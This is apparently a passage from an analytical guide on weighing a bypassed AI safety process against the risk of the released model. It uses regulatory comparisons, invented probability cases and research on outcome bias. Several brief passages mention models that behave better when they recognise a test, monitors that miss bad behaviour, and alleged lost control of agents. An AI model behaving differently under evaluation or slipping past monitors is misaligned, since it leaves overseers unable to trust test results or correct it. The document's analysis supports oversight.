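OpenAI's reported rush to release GPT-4o, with launch party invitations sent before testing began, might be closer to a structural error. If OpenAI's leaders would have released the model regardless of the test results, they were like a biased judge. Good results can show that the model was safe, but not that OpenAI would have acted on bad ones. OpenAI denied cutting corners, and a company can plan a launch party while still being willing to cancel it.

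A successful appeal often leads to a new trial rather than freedom for the defendant. A developer could similarly take a hosted model offline and repeat the review properly.

### What gives a harmless breach its weight

| | Can anyone check the result afterwards? | Does intent matter? | Does obstructing or corrupting oversight matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Usually, with a risk model | Yes, it can add a fine | Yes, even by accident |
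| Medicines | Only by sampling | Not for adulteration | Yes, blocking an inspection makes the drug adulterated |
| Aircraft | Only partly | Not for airworthiness | Yes, falsifying maintenance records can cost a company its certificate |
| Criminal trials | For most errors | Rarely | Yes, a biased judge voids the conviction |

Most of the disagreement between the four systems comes from the difference shown in the first column, which is whether an overseer can work out what harm a breach did. An overseer that can do this can forgive a harmless breach, but one that can't has to treat the breach itself as the problem. This is a reason to be lenient with an AI developer that skips a test outsiders can repeat on the same model, and strict with one that leaves them no way to find out what the test would have shown.

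Intent matters most to the NRC, which depends on plants to report honestly. By its standards, WizardLM-2's release would probably have been an ordinary mistake. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 would have been harder to excuse, because xAI published a dishonesty rate well above its own limit and released the model anyway, which looks at least like careless disregard. But publishing the score counts in xAI's favour, because it let outsiders see the breach.

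California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents, which raises the question of obstruction. If OpenAI had a duty to report the others and withheld them, that would be serious under the NRC's approach even if every incident was harmless. OpenAI may have had no such duty, and the state hasn't proven its claims.

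### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The biggest difference is that the NRC has risk figures that plants and inspectors can argue about, and AI regulators don't. The White and Yellow bands each cover a tenfold range. In the invented example of criminals hacking hospitals, the 90% range for expected harm spanned a factor of about 28. An estimate that uncertain would cover at least two bands of this width, so two honest analysts could easily choose different colours.

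The NRC doesn't always have good numbers either. It calls its approach "risk-informed", meaning that staff also consider evidence they can't quantify, and it has a separate method for grading findings by qualitative criteria. An AI regulator could start with qualitative criteria too, since they would be easier to defend than a precise boundary such as one in a million.

Another difficulty is that AI developers write the rules they might break, though nuclear plants write many of their own procedures too. One of the Watts Bar violations concerned TVA's own instruction to "stop when unsure". TVA argued that this was an aspiration the NRC couldn't enforce. The NRC disagreed, because federal regulations require plants to follow their written procedures for work that affects quality. The NRC (2019) noted in its enforcement manual that an inspection finding can also be a plant's failure to meet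 a standard it set for itself, even if no regulation required that standard.

However, the NRC also sets its own requirements, and plants need its approval for some changes. It presumes that a plant that meets its requirements is adequately safe. The same presumption isn't justified for an AI developer that follows its own framework, because the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored poorly.

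AI also has few past accidents to learn from. Damage to a reactor core is rare too, so nuclear analysts estimate the risk from more common events, such as a pump that doesn't start, and from models of how several failures could combine. AI developers have some comparable data, including how often attackers get past a filter and how often monitors miss bad behaviour, but they have no agreed model of how such failures would lead to a catastrophe. The rates are also less stable than those for pumps, because attackers adapt to new safeguards and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

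The NRC's separate enforcement track would be easier to copy than its colour-coded risk ratings, because an overseer can punish a false statement without calculating the chance of a disaster. But the overseer would need the power to investigate. At Watts Bar, the NRC could interview staff and compare the shift manager's answers with emails, yet it took more than five years to settle which violations were wilful and changed its mind about three of them. Someone who has only a company's framework and system card should be slow to call a breach deliberate.

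## Reaching a verdict without a specific incident

People often ask whether a bypassed safety process is worse than a dangerous model without having a specific release in mind. The NRC had emails and interviews as evidence at Watts Bar, but someone answering the general question has no such evidence and must rely on assumptions. Writers who don't state their assumptions usually still make them, by picturing one familiar case.

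### A procedure

1. Name the question. "Which matters more?" could be about the harm from this release, what the breach predicts about later ones, whether the developer did wrong, or what response is due. An argument that begins with one of these and ends with another will confuse its readers.

2. State the assumptions. For the model, these are its abilities, its safeguards and whether anyone can download it. For the missed step, they are what it would have caught and why the developer missed it. For the developer, they are its record and how dangerous its next few models are likely to be.

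3. Answer each question separately, with a range if the answer is a number. The answers may disagree, and there is no need to average them.

4. Find the assumption that would reverse the ranking. Economists call the point at which this happens a switching value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to calculate switching values for whichever option they prefer.

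5. Write the conclusion as a conditional, with that assumption in the "if" clause.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows how the fourth step works, using an invented project with benefits worth £3,540,000 and costs of £958,000, excluding the initial investment. The project is worthwhile as long as the initial investment is below £2,582,000. Officials expect to invest £2 million, so the investment could cost 29% more than expected before the verdict changed. If the margin had been 2%, they would have had to admit that the verdict was close to a guess.

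The four cases below use invented figures throughout. In each, the developer's main test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and the developer will release three more models. As before, the breach outweighs the model when

d × c × R > r

where r is the current release's chance of being dangerous, R is the total for the later ones, c is the 80% that the test catches, and d is the rise in how often we expect the developer to skip or overrule it.

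### A weak hosted model with a forgotten report

A company offers a small customer-service model through its website. The model passed every test, but the employee who was supposed to publish the results went on leave, and nobody noticed for three weeks that the results were unpublished. Stronger models were already public, so the chance that this one was dangerous was 0.1% before testing. Passing lowered it to about 0.02%.

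The lapse suggests that the company may forget other documents. But in the hospital studies, missing a routine step was weak evidence of missing harder ones, so suppose the company is only 1 percentage point more likely to skip a test. Suppose also that its next three models are stronger, with chances of 1%, 2% and 4% of being dangerous, so R is 7%. The breach then adds about 0.06 percentage points of risk, more than twice the risk from the current model.

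In this case the process matters more than the model, but both risks are too small to be much cause for concern. A reader who learned only the ranking would think the missing report was a serious problem. The ranking also reverses if d is below 0.4 points, and nobody could measure d that precisely.

The company broke a promise, though by mistake and probably without affecting anyone's decisions. It should publish the report, explain the delay, and change its release system so that no model can launch without a report. If it turned out that the company had held the report back because the model failed, the chance of danger would still be low, at 0.8%. But the company would have hidden a bad result, and the answers about its later releases, its conduct and the right response would have to change.

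### A highly capable model that passed every required step

Another company hosts a model that can do much of a professional hacker's work. It followed its framework exactly, and the model passed.

Suppose that before testing there was a 20% chance that the model had a danger the test is designed to detect, and a 10% chance that it had one the test can't detect. For example, the model might recognise tests and behave better during them, or criminals might find a use for it that the testers never considered. If the two dangers are independent, the chance that the model has at least one is 28%.

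Passing the test lowers the first chance from 20% to about 5%. The second, the chance of a hidden danger, stays at 10% because a model with a hidden danger is as likely to pass as one without. The overall chance is now about 15%. If the model passed ten more independent tests of the same kind, the overall chance would fall to 10% and no further. The company could then truthfully report eleven passes in a row, though a hidden danger would be as likely as it was before testing.

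With no breach, d is zero and only the model's danger matters. If someone later discovered a skipped step that raised d by 23 points, the three later models would each need about a 27% chance of being dangerous before the breach outweighed this model's danger. The assumed 10% chance of a hidden danger deserves more argument, because lowering it to 1% reduces the overall chance to about 6%.

The company broke none of its own rules, so a fine for breaking the framework would make no sense, and critics should direct their complaints at the framework itself. The company may still have acted badly if its staff knew what the test couldn't detect and presented the pass as proof of safety. Limiting access at first, watching how people use the model and paying for tests that cover what the current one misses would help more than a fine.

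### A model near a threshold whose failed test was overruled

A hosted model scores close to the level at which its developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. Before the main test, it has a 5% chance of being dangerous. It fails the test, which raises the chance to about 30%. An executive releases it anyway to keep the launch date, without asking why it failed.

Suppose one developer in five is careless and overrules half of its failed tests, while the others overrule 1 in 100. After overruling one failed test, this developer is 93% likely to be careless, and our estimate of how often it overrules failed tests rises by about 36 percentage points. If its next three models have chances of 10%, 20% and 40%, R is 70% and the breach adds about 20 percentage points.

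Even in the case with the worst breach, the model matters more, because the failed test is also strong evidence that the model is dangerous. But this ranking depends on the later chances. If they start at 15% and double from there, the breach and the model matter about equally, and if they start any higher, the breach matters more. A weaker test wouldn't reverse the ranking. If the test caught only 20% of dangerous models, the model would have a 9.5% chance of being dangerous and the breach would add 5 points.

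The bypassed safety process and the risk from the released model are each bad enough to act on, so an article shouldn't spend much space on which matters more. The developer should take the model offline, find out why it failed and retest it with a test it hasn't trained against. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should have the power to block the next release. The executive knew the rule and the test result, so the decision to release the model was wrong even if the new test shows that it is harmless.

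### Open weights released with one test missing

A developer publishes a model's weights after completing every required test except the main one. The outside laboratory that was going to run it had closed, and the developer didn't wait to find another. The reason had nothing to do with the model, so the chance that it is dangerous stays at 5%. Each of the next three releases also has a 5% chance, which makes R 15%. The breach outweighs the model if

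d > 5% ÷ (80% × 15%), or about 42 percentage points

That is a very large rise. In the earlier example of careful and careless developers, one skipped test raised the expected skipping rate by 23 points, and even proof of carelessness would have raised it by only 36. A rise of 23 points adds 2.8 points of risk from the later models, so on these assumptions the released model matters more. The ranking reverses if the chance for each later model is just over 9% instead of 5%.

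Because the weights are public, anyone with enough money and skill can run the missing test, and the result could change the ranking.

| State of the missing test | Chance the model is dangerous | Rise in the skipping rate needed for the breach to outweigh the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has run it | 5% | 42 points |
| The model passes it later | 1.2% | 10 points |
| The model fails it later | 30% | More than 100 points, which is impossible |

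If the model passes, the breach's 23 points are more than enough to outweigh the danger from the model. The breach is no worse than before, but the danger from the model is now lower.

The formula can also mislead. It attributes the whole 5% risk to the model, although the test would have caught 80% of dangerous models. If the developer had run the test and held back any model that failed, the chance of a dangerous release would have been 1%. Four of the five percentage points therefore come from skipping the test. "The model matters more than the breach" is true here only if it compares the risk from this release with the risk that the breach suggests for later ones, and a draft should say so.

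The developer knew it was skipping a required test and could have waited. Skipping the test knowingly is worse than forgetting it, though better than hiding a failure. Nobody can take back the released weights, so the developer should pay for the test now, publish the result, and host its next model instead of releasing the weights until testing is complete.

### Outcome bias

A draft shows outcome bias if changing only what happened afterward would change its verdict on the decision. Typical signs are phrases like "reckless, as events proved" and "a reasonable call, since no harm followed".

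*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on whether a decision's outcome affects how people judge it. In one, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case was a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students gave it an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Across seven pairs of cases like this, the gap averaged 0.70. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

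In another experiment, 41 students rated decisions on a scale from −30 to 30, including a doctor's decision to skip an X-ray. The patient had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and the doctor had agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance was at least 20%. The X-ray would have detected 80% of cancers and given false alarms for 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would have raised her chance to only about 17%. Since the X-ray couldn't have justified treatment and carried costs and risks, the doctor was right to skip it. Students rated that decision −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer.

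The students also gave much higher ratings to a doctor who did the X-ray, 16.8 if the patient was healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. This matters for people who put process first, because the students were giving credit for a test that should never have been done.

The effect on the skipped test nearly disappeared in a later experiment, where 29 students who had all said that outcomes shouldn't count rated skipping it −10.5 with one outcome and −11.0 with the other. They still showed a bias across all the cases together, and it also affected their predictions of the doctor's future competence. Someone using one bad release to predict a developer's next one could easily make the same mistake.

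The main finding has held up in a much larger study. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 people the heart operation case and showed each person only one ending. On the scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count. Among the 44 who didn't, the gap was still 0.75.

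The evidence about moral judgements is weaker. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to confirm an earlier finding that chance outcomes affect people's views of how ethical a decision was. We can therefore learn more from the experiments about judgements of whether a release was sensible than about judgements of whether the developer did wrong.

Outcomes are sometimes relevant. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. Outsiders judging an AI company are often in that position, so a harmful release is a good reason to investigate what the company knew. Once that is clear, the verdict on the decision should be based on what the company knew. One way to check a draft is to write the paragraph judging the decision before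 the paragraph describing what happened next.

### Other errors in a draft

Writers often treat an allegation as a finding, usually by using a verb such as "violated" without saying who decided that a violation occurred. The sentence should name the accuser and the rule, and give the company's reply. Any calculation should also account for the doubt. If there is a 60% chance that a breach happened, a rise of 23 points in the expected skipping rate shrinks to about 14.

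Another error is to use one famous case as a base rate, as in "Challenger shows that skipped steps end in disaster". Suppose companies bypass a step in 1,000 releases, and 5 of those cause serious harm. They follow every step in another 9,000 releases, and 45 of those cause serious harm. The rate is 0.5% in both groups, so the releases with a bypass were no more likely to cause serious harm. A journalist who described only the five disasters that followed a bypass could still make bypasses look dangerous. To support the claim that bypasses lead to disaster, a writer also needs data on the releases that caused no harm and those that followed every step.

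Some drafts call a model safe because nothing has happened. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a quick check doctors can use for this kind of claim to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications. If something hasn't happened in n cases, where n is more than 30, the highest risk consistent with that record is about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. A developer that has skipped a step in 60 releases without causing harm could still have a 5% risk of causing harm with each release. Even that estimate assumes the releases are alike, but later models are usually more capable.

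The rule can also exaggerate a risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule puts the upper limit on its risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's known risk of 0.15%. But doctors already had some idea of what to expect. If they thought the new dye would probably be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure its risk was below 0.75%, the same 167 patients would lower that limit to 0.11%. Similarly, a year without incidents is more reassuring for a model slightly better than its predecessors than for one with new abilities.

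An estimate that looks cautious can even understate a danger. James Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of 3 ÷ n gave a high estimate of the test's false-alarm rate, which put the chance that she had the disorder at only 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues took into account what was already known about the test and put the chance at 5.3%. A developer could make the same mistake the first time its test flags a model. If it assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate, it will be too quick to overrule the flag.

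The last error is to rank things measured on different scales. "The broken promise is worse than the risk" compares a wrong with an amount of harm. HM Treasury warns officials against using its summary figures to compare proposals with different objectives, for much the same reason. For benefits that nobody can price, it suggests working out how large the benefit would have to be to change the decision, then asking whether that size is believable. In the open-weights case, the model's risk exceeds the breach's by 2.2 percentage points. Anyone who still ranks the breach first must think that the broken promise is, in itself, at least as bad as a 2.2% chance of a dangerous release. Not everyone will accept that, but it gives people a specific claim to debate.

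### Two sample paragraphs

A defence of putting the process first might read:

If a developer is going to release several more models, each more dangerous than the last, overruling a required test can matter more than the risk from the model being tested, which may well be harmless. Managers who set aside one bad result without investigating it are more likely to set aside the next, and outsiders may not find out until after the release. Nobody has measured how much more likely this becomes. A late document would be far weaker evidence that managers will ignore future bad results, and the argument is also weaker if the developer has since made the test impossible to skip.

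A defence of putting the model first might read:

If a model could do serious harm, its danger usually matters more than whether the developer followed its own rules. A developer can complete every step of its safety framework and still release a model with dangers that its tests can't detect. Breaches deserve attention, partly because a skipped or failed test can make it more likely that the model is dangerous. But when the breach was minor and later models will be about as risky as this one, experts should spend their limited time on the model's abilities and safeguards. The breach could deserve more of that time if the next models are much more dangerous.

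### Questions for a developer

A developer can replace many of these assumptions with facts by answering a few questions.

1. Which version of your framework applied on the release date, and which steps did it require?
2. When did you finish each test, and on which version of the model?
3. How many times did you run each test, and what was every result?
4. If you skipped a step or overruled a result, who decided, and what did they know at the time?
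5. Who could have stopped the release, and what result would have made them do it?
6. Which dangers can't your tests detect, and what protects the public from those?
7. Who can get the model, and how quickly could you withdraw it?
8. What have you changed since the breach, and how can someone outside the company check?
9. What result would make you hold back your next model?
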